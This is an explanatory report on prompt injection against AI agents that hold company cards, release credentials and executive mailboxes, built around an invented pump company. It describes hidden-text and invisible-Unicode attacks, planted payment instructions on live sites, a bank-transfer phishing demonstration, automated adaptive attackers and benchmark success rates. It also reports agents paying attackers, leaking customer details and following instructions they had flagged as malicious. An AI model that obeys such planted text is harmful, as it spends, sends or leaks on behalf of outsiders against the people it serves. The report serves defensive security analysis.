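# Prompt injection risks in agents with access to corporate credit cards, deployment pipelines and executive email

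## How text that an agent reads becomes an instruction it follows

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model. Someone with no authority over the software writes text that the model treats as an instruction. The name dates from 2022, when most language models only answered questions and the usual damage was an answer that the developers had tried to prevent. Companies have since connected these models to payment cards, software release systems and mailboxes, so an attacker can now use an injection to spend money, publish code or send mail in someone else's name.

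### One cycle of an agent's work

An *agent* is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools, such as a browser, a command line, a mailbox or a payment account. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent more fully as a system that takes in material from its surroundings, keeps track of its state between turns, makes and carries out plans, and changes its surroundings by calling tools or communicating with other agents. The ability to change things makes injection more harmful, because a person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but the money from an agent's bad payment may be gone before anyone checks it.

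Tolland Pumps, an invented company, serves as the example here. It sells laboratory pumps and the control software that customers install with them, and it runs three agents. The purchasing agent orders supplies with a company card that has a monthly limit of 20,000 dollars. The release agent sorts the bug reports that customers file on the public site where Tolland keeps its code. It runs inside the company's *pipeline* (the automated jobs that test, build and publish the software), which also holds the credentials for publishing a new version. A *credential* is a password, key, token or card number that lets its holder act in a system. The mail assistant reads and sends email for the chief executive.

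Suppose the office manager asks the purchasing agent to reorder filter cartridges from the cheapest supplier that can deliver by Friday. A host program combines Tolland's standing instructions, the manager's request and a description of each available tool into an input for the model. The model replies with a *tool call*, a short structured message that names a tool and the values to use with it, here the page-opening tool and the address of a supplier's catalogue. The host program, not the model, runs the call, using whatever credentials the tool needs, and adds the result to the model's input. The model uses this longer input to write its next call, which might open a second catalogue or pay for an order, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the tool call as the moment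 that matters for security, because that is when generated text has an effect on the outside world.

When an agent reads a supplier's catalogue page for an office manager, the text the supplier wrote becomes part of the same input as the manager's request. *Untrusted text* is anything an agent reads that an outsider could have written or altered. The term covers honest pages as well as hostile ones because nobody can reliably tell them apart beforehand.

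### One stream of text

Most software keeps commands separate from the data they operate on. When it doesn't, attackers can exploit the gap, and the best-known example is SQL injection. An attacker types part of a database command into a field on a web page, and a carelessly written site passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input separately so that the database never interprets the input as a command.

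Language models have no separate slot for data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that a model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far. The distinction between instructions and data exists in the developer's mind. The post concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also attributes the weakness to the fact that current agents generally have to combine the developer's trusted instructions and outside data into one input.

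Developers try to mark the source of each passage by wrapping it in *role tags*, which label it as standing instructions, a user's request, the model's own earlier writing or the output of a tool. They also train the model to use tool output without obeying instructions in it. But the tags are part of the same stream of text as everything else, and the model has only been trained to follow them, with no separate program to enforce them.

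*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports a test in which a model recognized its own reasoning by its style, and role tags made almost no difference. The researchers built classifiers that estimate, from a model's internal activations, which role the model has assigned to a passage. They trained the classifiers on identical passages in different tags, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they ran a short conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, an openly downloadable OpenAI model, and examined the passages that contained the model's reasoning. The classifier gave these passages an average probability of being the model's reasoning of 85 percent with the correct tags, 83 percent with no tags, and 85 percent when the researchers tagged the entire conversation as the user's.

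In a slightly different case, an agent opens a web page and reads text that is written like a user's request but sits inside the tag for tool output. Style again had more effect than the tag. In three models, the classifiers assigned a probability of between 79 and 88 percent that such text came from the user.

To test whether style causes obedience, which readings from inside a model do not prove, the researchers also reworded some planted passages to remove the imitated style while keeping the argument. The attacks' success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. That drop seems to me too large to be chance, though it concerns only one kind of imitation. The classifiers also need access to a model's internals, which outsiders do not have for the closed models that many companies rent.

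### Orders from the user and orders from strangers

In the earliest attacks, the user typed the hostile text, usually to get a chatbot to break its own rules. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of attacks in which someone other than the user plants the text in something the model will read, and named them indirect prompt injection. In one demonstration, instructions hidden from the user on a web page changed the behavior of Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read whatever page the user had open in the browser.

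They also classified the ways an attacker can deliver such text. The attacker can leave it on a web page or in a code repository for a model to retrieve, email it to someone whose assistant reads their mail, or trick people into pasting it themselves. A short first instruction can also lead the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, which leaves less text for a filter to detect.

For a company, direct and planted prompt injection differ in who can attack. An employee who types a harmful order into the purchasing agent has an account, a name and some authority to buy things. Someone who plants instructions in a catalogue page that the agent reads can attack without any of these. Planted instructions are the usual worry with agents, so "prompt injection" on its own mostly refers to them.

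### The confused deputy

Computer security called the underlying problem the "confused deputy" long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translated users' code into a form the machine could run, had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

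According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from both its operators and its user but could not specify which it was using for a given write. The compiler was a *confused deputy*, a program that misuses its legitimate authority because someone without that authority induces it to. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the same problem in agents: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

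Tolland's purchasing agent is in the same position as the compiler. The company gives it authority over the card, but it chooses what to buy based on text that includes material from suppliers. The agent's problem is harder to fix than the compiler's. Hardy's colleagues could change the system so that the compiler declared whose authority it was using for each file, but a language model cannot dependably identify which sentence in its input led to a call. This is why David C describes it as an "inherently confusable deputy".

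Ordinary access checks do not catch this because they do not test whether anyone at Tolland wanted the action. Suppose a planted instruction leads the purchasing agent to pay 4,000 dollars to an attacker's account. The payment passes every check because the card is valid, the amount is under the limit, the agent has a payment tool, and the account number has the right number of digits. The agent therefore has *permission* for the payment, meaning that its accounts and tools allow it, whether or not the task needs it.

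*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) found the same gap in the public code of four widely available software packages for building agents: LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All four let a developer choose which tools an agent may use, but by default none checked whether a particular call, with its particular values, was allowed before running it. In a test with a mock merchant, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a pre-written malicious call that changed the merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain ran it. Developers can add the missing check themselves, but a company that has not considered the problem probably does not have one.

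The logs also look normal afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five other national cyber agencies co-wrote, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker gets in through a minor tool connected to the agent, then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs record every action under the agent's own trusted identity, which delays detection. An attacker who planted text instead of compromising a tool would leave the same kind of log.

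### Where outsiders' text gets in

Each of Tolland's agents has to read outsiders' text to do its job at all.

| Agent | Text it reads | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Product pages | Any seller whose page turns up in a search |
| | Quotes | Any supplier, invited or not |
| | Payment descriptions | Anyone who sends a payment or requests one |
| Release agent | Bug reports | Anyone with an account on the code-hosting site |
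| | Code comments | Contributors, and the authors of outside code that the software uses |
| | Proposed changes | Anyone with an account on the code-hosting site |
| Mail assistant | Emails and attachments | Anyone who has the chief executive's address |
| | Calendar invitations | Anyone who has the chief executive's address |

Researchers have described many of these routes. Greshake and colleagues list web pages, emails and code repositories, and Mellafe Zuvic adds support tickets and product descriptions. Ye and colleagues cite an attack in which an emailed invitation let outsiders locate the target, extract data and switch on a boiler. By the same reasoning, the table includes a payment's description field, since a stranger fills it in and the agent reads it.

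An agent needs to act on some of the instructions in the material it reads, so telling it to ignore all of them would not work. A good bug report consists largely of instructions (install this version, run this command, look for this error), and a release agent that acted on none of them could not reproduce the bug. Emails to a chief executive are full of requests, and the mail assistant is there to handle some of them. The agent has to judge which requests are part of its task, and an attacker can write a request that seems to belong there.

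A seller may not need a request that looks out of place. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers who control only the content attached to their own product. The planted text told a buyer's agent to favour the product, to connect it with what the agent already knew about the buyer, and to offer help with adopting it. The text changed no product facts and gave the agent no new permissions. The buyers, which were language models, accepted the product more often in every combination tested, by 34 to 77 percentage points on average depending on the test environment. The size of the effect on people is unknown. For Tolland, though, an attack like this would end in an order for a real product, with plausible reasons attached.

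### Text that people cannot see

The office manager delegated the shopping to avoid reading catalogue pages, so planted text can sit there in full view. Attackers who expect a human reader can hide it. The simplest ways are to make the letters white on a white background, shrink them to zero size, or place them beyond the edge of the screen. A person sees the page as the browser draws it, but software that extracts the words usually discards colour, size and position, and passes all the words to the model. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's screening system to find. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 that it had observed hidden or manipulated instructions on live websites.

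A less obvious method uses invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in computer text, includes a block of *tag characters* that match the ordinary keyboard characters one for one. Most fonts draw nothing for them, so a sentence written in tag characters takes up no space on the screen, but software still receives it.

*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined the screens where people approve new tools for an agent under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. Of eight techniques for planting instructions in a tool's description, only the one that used Unicode tag characters, which are normally invisible, got past human review.

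Once the hidden text gets past the reviewer, the model must still decode the characters and obey. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) gave five models trivia questions with an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Without hints, the models complied at most 1.1 percent of the time when they had no tools, and at most 11 percent when they could run code. Compliance came close to 100 percent in the worst cases, but only when the prompt explained that a hidden message was there and the model could run code to decode it. An outsider who controls only an email or a web page cannot normally put such a hint in the trusted part of the prompt.

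Criminals have also used the same characters to hide words from spam filters. Microsoft reported in September 2026 that the number of emails matching its search for hidden instructions rose from about 21,000 on February 8 to more than 1.3 million the next day. The messages its researchers sampled were loan scams that had an invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding" and contained no instructions for an AI system.

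## How often attacks are tried and how often they succeed

Searches for hidden instructions often turn up other material, such as the loan scams Microsoft found. On the web, false alarms are usually articles about prompt injection, because they quote the same phrases attackers use.

### Planted instructions on the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers searched for well-known injection phrases, used Google's Gemini model to judge whether each match looked out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the instructions were pranks, advice on how to summarise the page, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI systems away. A few pages tried to steal data, and others told the agent to delete every file on its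 user's machine. The researchers thought all of this fairly crude. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but they gave no totals, so it may have grown from a very small base.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the archive's October 2025 edition. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387. Of these, 95 percent follow one of 54 templates, and the most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. Only 13 of the instructions are requests for private data, and 157 are attempts to make the model run a destructive command.

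Many of the planted instructions came from site owners defending themselves. About 4,100 are meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 are meant to expose automated visitors. The true number of planted instructions is probably higher, because the researchers searched for known phrases on public pages, and a site can show its instructions only to AI agents.

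Large companies have used prompt injection too. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company had sent the prompts to counter abuse, but an agent that complied would still have given the company its owner's data.

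Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the instructions they found by presenting each page in four formats to 13 models and asking for a summary. Closed commercial models followed the planted instruction in 0.6 percent of runs and small open models in 4.2 percent. In six runs the model warned that the page contained a malicious instruction and then followed it. These rates don't transfer directly to Tolland's agents, which have tools and longer tasks, but they suggest that most planted instructions on the web today are weak.

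Security companies have looked for the more dangerous cases. Of the attempts Unit 42 detected, 28.6 percent aimed to make the model produce irrelevant output, the most common goal, while 14.2 percent tried to destroy data and 6.2 percent tried to trigger a payment or purchase. Unit 42 did not publish the totals behind these shares. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, from the security company Forcepoint, describes ten instructions on live sites, including one that asked for a secret key and one that tried to delete what looked like a backup folder. Both companies' reports include the same website with the same instruction to send 5,000 dollars, so adding up their findings would count some attempts twice.

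Sewani takes the repeated wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling, but Google mostly saw individual site owners running experiments or playing jokes. Repeated wording fits both explanations, since people copy jokes from each other.

Neither Unit 42 nor Sewani names a victim. Unit 42 found a scam page with 24 injections, all meant to get its advertisement past an AI reviewer, but knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad checker. It graded attacks by the attacker's goal because it had little information on which ones succeeded.

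### What arrives by email

In the email that security companies have examined, the usual target is the filter in front of the mailbox, not an assistant like Tolland's.

Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, reported in May 2026 that the kind of injection that makes headlines, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, made up less than 1 percent of what they saw. Far more often, a scammer had hidden ordinary text in a message so that an AI filter would classify the message as harmless. One fake cloud storage notice contained the small print of an Adidas newsletter in font size zero. Another scam contained a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background.

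A month later, their colleagues Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections Sublime was seeing were attempts to get a harmless verdict from AI security tools. They also described a more elaborate campaign, in which the attacker hid text meant for the security scanner below an ordinary password-stealing lure. The hidden text contained a fake record of browser tabs and some sentences written as if an AI assistant were thinking aloud.

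Sublime uses "prompt injection" broadly enough to include newsletter small print. That text contains no instructions, so it falls outside the definition used here, and counting such messages is little help in measuring attacks on assistants that can send mail or open files. Bertiger and Wescott say that attacks on agents that manage mailboxes are mostly demonstrations, and they expect few real ones until such agents are common. That seems plausible, but if so, the present low numbers are a poor guide to what will happen once more companies install these agents.

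Barracuda, another email security company, described an October 2026 phishing campaign aimed at both the reader and the reader's AI assistant, but did not say how widespread it was, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026).

Few cases of harm from prompt injection are known, but OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, again ranked it first on its list for language-model applications in 2026, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026).

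### FrontierBreach

To measure how often a capable agent would obey a well-made attack, testers have to attack agents on purpose and record the *attack success rate*, the share of test attacks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Counts of attempted attacks don't measure this.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from November 2026, is one of the newest such tests. It starts from GDPval, a set of realistic professional tasks that OpenAI built to measure how well models do office work. PromptArmor's software inserts attacks into these tasks, modelled on attacks its researchers had found in the real world. For example, the agent might have to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy using material that includes an attacker's text. The attacker's goals include stealing data, installing ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) and changing systems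 without permission.

PromptArmor ran each case five times on each model, with every model set to medium effort. It describes its success check as deterministic, which in tests like this normally means that fixed code rather than another model looks for the harmful effect. The table shows results for 12 of the 22 models, with 95 percent margins of error.

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Margin (percentage points) |
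|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 22.4% | ±5.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
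| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

Grok 4.5 followed the attacker's instructions about 38 times as often as Gemini 4 Carbon. Newer versions are not always safer, since Kimi K3.1 Pro did much worse than Kimi K3, although Grok 4.7 did much better than Grok 4.5. Among the best-performing models, the margins of error overlap so much that neighbouring models could easily switch places in a second test.

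All the rates are consistent with 210 runs per model, which would be 42 cases run five times each. If so, Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4 percent comes from only five successful runs. These could be five different attacks that each worked once, or a single attack that worked every time. A company would want to know which, because the two call for different responses.

PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has a commercial reason to show that models are vulnerable. It advertises the test as having the highest attack success rates on leading models from every developer, so the rates describe attacks chosen for their strength. They are probably much higher than the success rates of the random-number pranks on the open web, but they may be about right for an attacker who has done some preparation.

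### System cards and public contests

Developers publish their own results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct injections and 97.13 percent of indirect ones. About 2.9 percent of indirect injections therefore succeeded, which is the relevant rate for agents that read outsiders' text.

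Safeguards around a model can greatly reduce how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat compared figures for a browser agent from Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. When the model reasoned before acting, attacks succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts without the extra safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. With the safeguards on and reasoning off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments.

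OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 gave only one figure for prompt injection, a score of 0.963 against attacks OpenAI already knew about. The previous model had scored 0.998. If the scores are shares of attacks resisted, the failure rate rose from 0.2 to 3.7 percent.

Dziemian (2026) reported the results of a public contest run by Gray Swan, a security company, with help from the British and US governments' AI testing bodies and several developers. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, ideally without the user noticing. They succeeded at least once against every model.

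An earlier month-long contest covered 50 agents, including shopping assistants, email agents and financial assistants. Participants made more than two million attempts and broke every agent, whatever model it used, according to the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*. The Decoder reported that overall success rates ranged from 1.5 to 6.7 percent, depending on the model. Attacks placed in websites, documents or emails succeeded 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly. The models are now several generations old, so these rates are out of date, but the contest shows that an agent can resist the great majority of attempts and still be compromised.

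These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. PromptArmor counts runs against selected attacks. A contest counts every attempt, including beginners' first guesses, which lowers the average success rate. The statement that every model broke requires only one success per model among thousands of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 figure covers known attacks, which its developers have had time to train against. Anthropic's 0.5 percent reflects safeguards that a company may not get if it runs the bare model inside someone else's software. So a company cannot assume that the lowest published figure for its model applies to its own agent. Tolland would learn more from testing its mail assistant with the tools, permissions and filters it actually has.

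### Attackers who learn from failure

For a while, researchers mostly compared defences on fixed lists of attacks. The best-known test of this kind, AgentDojo (2024), pairs ordinary tasks with planted instructions in simulated environments such as a bank and a travel service. The planted instructions vary mainly in framing: one version tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, for instance, and another is made to look like a system message.

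A good score on the AgentDojo test is now weak evidence of safety. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that compares each proposed action with a plan made from the user's request. Attacks succeeded in 0.34 percent of runs on AgentDojo and 5.94 percent on AgentLure, a newer test in which the planted text looks like evidence the agent needs for its task. The researchers used a different model for each test, so some of the gap may come from the models.

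Real attackers also go beyond a fixed list. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker revises the text after each failure, often with the particular defence in mind. Researchers tried this on 12 recent defences whose originally reported attack success rates were mostly near zero. They used both automated search and human attackers, and put in far more effort than the original testers had. The attack success rate rose above 90 percent for most of the defences. The original scores were accurate for the attacks on the list, but they were poor predictors of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

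Software can now do much of this revising. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker, built at Google, that first studies which tools an agent has and where outsiders' text can enter. It then maps possible routes, such as from a calendar entry through the agent's planning to an outgoing email. After each test, it identifies where the attack stopped. For example, the agent may never have opened the calendar entry, or it may have read the entry and planned to send the email but met a confirmation step. One part of the system uses this information to look for new routes, while another tries to complete or repeat attacks that have come close.

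About half of ASPIRE's tests succeeded, and finding each vulnerability cost two dollars or less. The main target was an agent running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model than the ones at the top of PromptArmor's table. Unlike an outside attacker, ASPIRE wrote the user's innocent request as well as the planted text, so it could plant something in the calendar and then have the user ask the agent to review the calendar. Someone attacking Tolland would have to guess what the chief executive will ask, although some requests, such as "summarise my new email", are easy to guess.

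### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an attacker keeps sending emails to Tolland's mail assistant, and each one has a probability *p* of success. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of at least one success is whatever remains:

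1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate in PromptArmor's test, at 2.4 percent. At that rate, an attacker has a 22 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, a slightly better than even chance in 29, and a 91 percent chance in 100. At Claude Fable 5.2's rate of 10 percent, seven attempts give the attacker better than even odds. Even the 0.5 percent rate that Anthropic measured for Opus 4.8 with safeguards would give an attacker a 39 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

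These results are very sensitive to *p*, which nobody knows precisely. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best result in the test, but the margin of error on its rate runs from 0.2 to 4.6 percent. An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is about 18 percent at the low end of that range and about 99 percent at the high end.

Real attempts are not independent, either, so the error can go in both directions, and the variety of attempts can matter more than their number. If Gemini 4 Carbon's five failures all came from one of 42 attacks, which worked every time while the other 41 never did, the average rate would still be 2.4 percent. An attacker who picked one of the 42 at random and sent it 100 times would then have a 2.4 percent chance of succeeding, because repeating a text that doesn't work gains nothing. An attacker who sent each of the 42 once would be certain to succeed.

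Large collections of attacks can have less variety than their size suggests. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports that a red team (people hired to attack a system to test it) may be finding the same injection thousands of times, and that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. Attackers on the web also repeat themselves, with 54 templates behind nearly all the instructions planted there.

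An adaptive attacker succeeds more often than the formula predicts, because each failure helps improve the next attempt, which raises *p*. A watchful company can lower *p* again. If Tolland notices three strange emails from one sender and blocks the address, that sender's other 97 attempts never reach the assistant.

The attacker may be able to make those attempts outside Tolland's mailbox. Anyone who can rent the same model can set up a similar assistant, fail against it a hundred times in private, and then send Tolland the one email that worked. Tolland would see a single attempt with a high chance of success. The attacker could also send that email to every other company with a similar assistant, and many of those assistants might fail on the same day.

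## Spending with a company card or payment account

A successful attack on Tolland's purchasing agent could cost the company anywhere from a few dollars a month to the card's whole $20,000 limit. The loss depends on which step of the purchase the attacker's text changes and whether anything other than the agent checks that step.

### From request to settlement

Suppose the office manager asks the agent to order 40 boxes of the cheapest filter cartridges. The best honest offer is 30 dollars a box, or 1,200 dollars in total. A seller who charges 34 dollars a box can plant text that leads the agent to rank its cartridges first, and Tolland then pays 160 dollars too much. An attacker can also lead the agent to order the right product from a lookalike shop that takes the money and ships nothing.

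Next the agent fills a cart. Injected text that changes the order from 40 boxes to 400 raises the bill to 12,000 dollars, which is still under the card's limit. A changed delivery address sends the goods to a thief through no fault of the supplier. Unit 42's *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty* describes a page of discount codes with hidden text that adds a 100-dollar gift card to the cart. A buyer who sees only the total may assume the extra 100 dollars is tax. Unit 42's staff invented this scenario with help from language models and do not report seeing it happen.

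At checkout, the agent supplies the card details. If it can read the card number, injected text can lead it to type the number into an attacker's form, and the attacker can then spend without the agent's help. Some payment systems avoid this by giving the agent a *payment token*, a substitute number that works only for particular uses. A single purchase can also become a subscription at checkout. A 49-dollar monthly charge comes to 588 dollars a year, and on a card statement it looks like any other software fee.

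The seller's bank then sends a request through the card network to the *issuer*, the bank that gave Tolland the card. The issuer approves or declines it within seconds. The money moves at settlement, usually a few days later. The issuer sees the merchant, the amount and the type of business, but normally not the list of goods, so it cannot tell that the agent ordered ten times too many cartridges.

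### Steering a choice and ordering a payment

An attacker can steer a purchase that the manager asked for, as with the 34-dollar cartridges, or order a payment that nobody asked for, such as a transfer to the attacker's account.

An ordered payment is usually larger, but it is easier to find afterwards because anyone who compares the month's charges with the month's requests will see that it matches none of them. A steered purchase is harder to notice because it matches a request, the cartridges arrive and work, and the extra 160 dollars is part of a price that looks ordinary. If Tolland reorders every month, it overpays by 1,920 dollars a year and may never find out.

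### Payment instructions on live websites

In 2026, security companies found several instructions planted on public websites telling AI agents to make payments. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes one that was disguised as part of the agent's task. The site posed as documentation for a Python library, and its operator had filled it with keywords to rank highly in searches about installation errors. According to its hidden text, buying a three-dollar licence key would fix the error. The site accepted cards and cryptocurrency, and it displayed a made-up key after a cryptocurrency payment.

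The operator put one copy of the instruction off screen and another in the page's structured data, a block where websites list facts such as prices for search engines. Zscaler suggests that some agents treat this block as more reliable than ordinary page text.

Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent that had browsing and payment tools, no spending limit and no real money. Four models paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all four. Zscaler does not report how many times it tested each model, so this result is not an attack success rate like those in PromptArmor's test.

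Another site in the same report imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text described the fake address as the genuine one. None of the 26 models treated the fake site as genuine when Zscaler also gave them the real one. Without the real site, one model accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and a different model accepted it when it appeared alone. This is a reason for Tolland to give its purchasing agent a list of its suppliers' real addresses, so that the agent does not have to search for them.

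Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* includes three payment instructions besides the 5,000-dollar PayPal one that Sewani also found. One told an agent to subscribe to a paid plan, another to donate, and the third to buy running shoes for 45 dollars. The shoe site is also on Zscaler's list of sites connected to the licence scam, so the two companies probably found the same operator. Sewani found a donation request on a different site, again with a link to a Stripe payment page. Some of the donation requests may come from site owners hoping for tips from visiting agents rather than from organised fraudsters.

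None of these reports documents a loss. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an OECD entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that the campaigns Zscaler found caused financial losses. Zscaler's report does not support that claim, and the entry's text is labeled "AI generated". Zscaler found that the scam's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, so the payments may have come from earlier scams.

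Small losses could still have gone unnoticed, because outside researchers cannot see payments into an attacker's Stripe or PayPal account, and few companies would investigate a three-dollar charge for a software licence.

### The two-cent transfer at bunq

An attacker can also reach an agent by sending money to its owner. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test at bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent 0.02 euros to a customer's account and put a prompt injection in the transfer's description field.

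The attack took effect only when the customer made a routine request to the bank's AI assistant, such as asking to see recent transactions. The assistant fetched the records, including the attacker's transaction description, and then showed the customer a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. The message appeared inside the bank's app and could mention the customer's real transactions, so it was much more convincing than an ordinary phishing email.

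bunq already had filters against prompt injection. They caught a crude version of the attack, but the researchers had written the successful one to look like normal transaction data. This was a controlled demonstration in which no customer lost money, and the bank has since fixed the problem. The account comes from Blue41, the security firm that found the flaw and sells protection against such attacks.

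The attack is cheap to repeat. Sending 0.02 euros to each of 10,000 accounts would cost 200 euros, although the attacker would need the account numbers. Tolland's purchasing agent also reads payment descriptions, so it is exposed to the same attack. It could do more damage than bunq's assistant did in the test, because it can make payments.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Card payments rest on the assumption that a person clicks "buy". Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let merchants and banks check what a person has authorised an agent to do. Its main tool is the *mandate*, a digitally signed record of what the agent may buy. A computer creates the signature by combining the record with a secret key. Others can then check that the holder of the key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since.

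AP2's 2026 *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires two mandates for each purchase. The *checkout mandate* covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while the *payment mandate* covers the money and goes to the companies that supply the card details and process the payment. The payment mandate contains a code computed from the merchant's version of the cart, so an attacker cannot use it to pay for a different cart.

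If the office manager is at her desk, the purchase runs as follows:

1. The agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs it.
2. The agent passes the cart to a *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved.
3. The manager reads the cart there and signs both mandates.
4. The company that holds her card details checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential.
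5. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against its own cart and requests payment.
6. The issuer approves or declines.

This would stop the hidden gift card purchase as long as the screen lists every item and the manager reads the list, but people who have to approve many purchases tend to stop reading the lists.

The manager can also sign *open* mandates in advance, so that she doesn't have to be present for the purchase. These set limits and do not name a particular cart. The limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include the permitted merchants, the amount of each payment, a total budget, how often the agent may pay, and an expiry time. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs *closed* mandates for that cart with its own key, and the companies handling the payment check them against her limits. In the documentation's example, the user allows up to $200 at one named shop for one hour,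 and the agent spends $199.

The specification defines the maximum payment in whole cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. If two companies' software read such a figure differently, a limit could be wrong by a factor of 100.

A hijacked agent could also try to use one open mandate for several purchases. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* requires the agent's software to prevent this, using receipts that the agent's language model cannot alter. Card networks and payment processors may also reject the extra purchases, but they are not required to. Tolland would therefore depend partly on its own agent software being well built.

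### *Whispers of Wealth*

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested whether prompt injection still works in a shop that uses AP2. They built the shop from four agents, which handled shopping, the merchant's catalogue, payment processing and customers' stored payment details. All four ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model now several generations old. In every trial of the shopping attack, the customer wanted basketball shoes for outdoor use.

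The researchers first ran ten trials without an attack, and the agent never put an irrelevant product first. Then they hid an instruction in one product's description, and the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six of them, the choice plainly contradicted what the customer had asked for, such as a particular brand. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so the effect of the instruction is less clear.

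In another ten trials, the attacker was a customer who typed instructions to make the shop reveal other customers' details. The shop revealed them in two trials, and in three others it started to retrieve them but did not reveal them.

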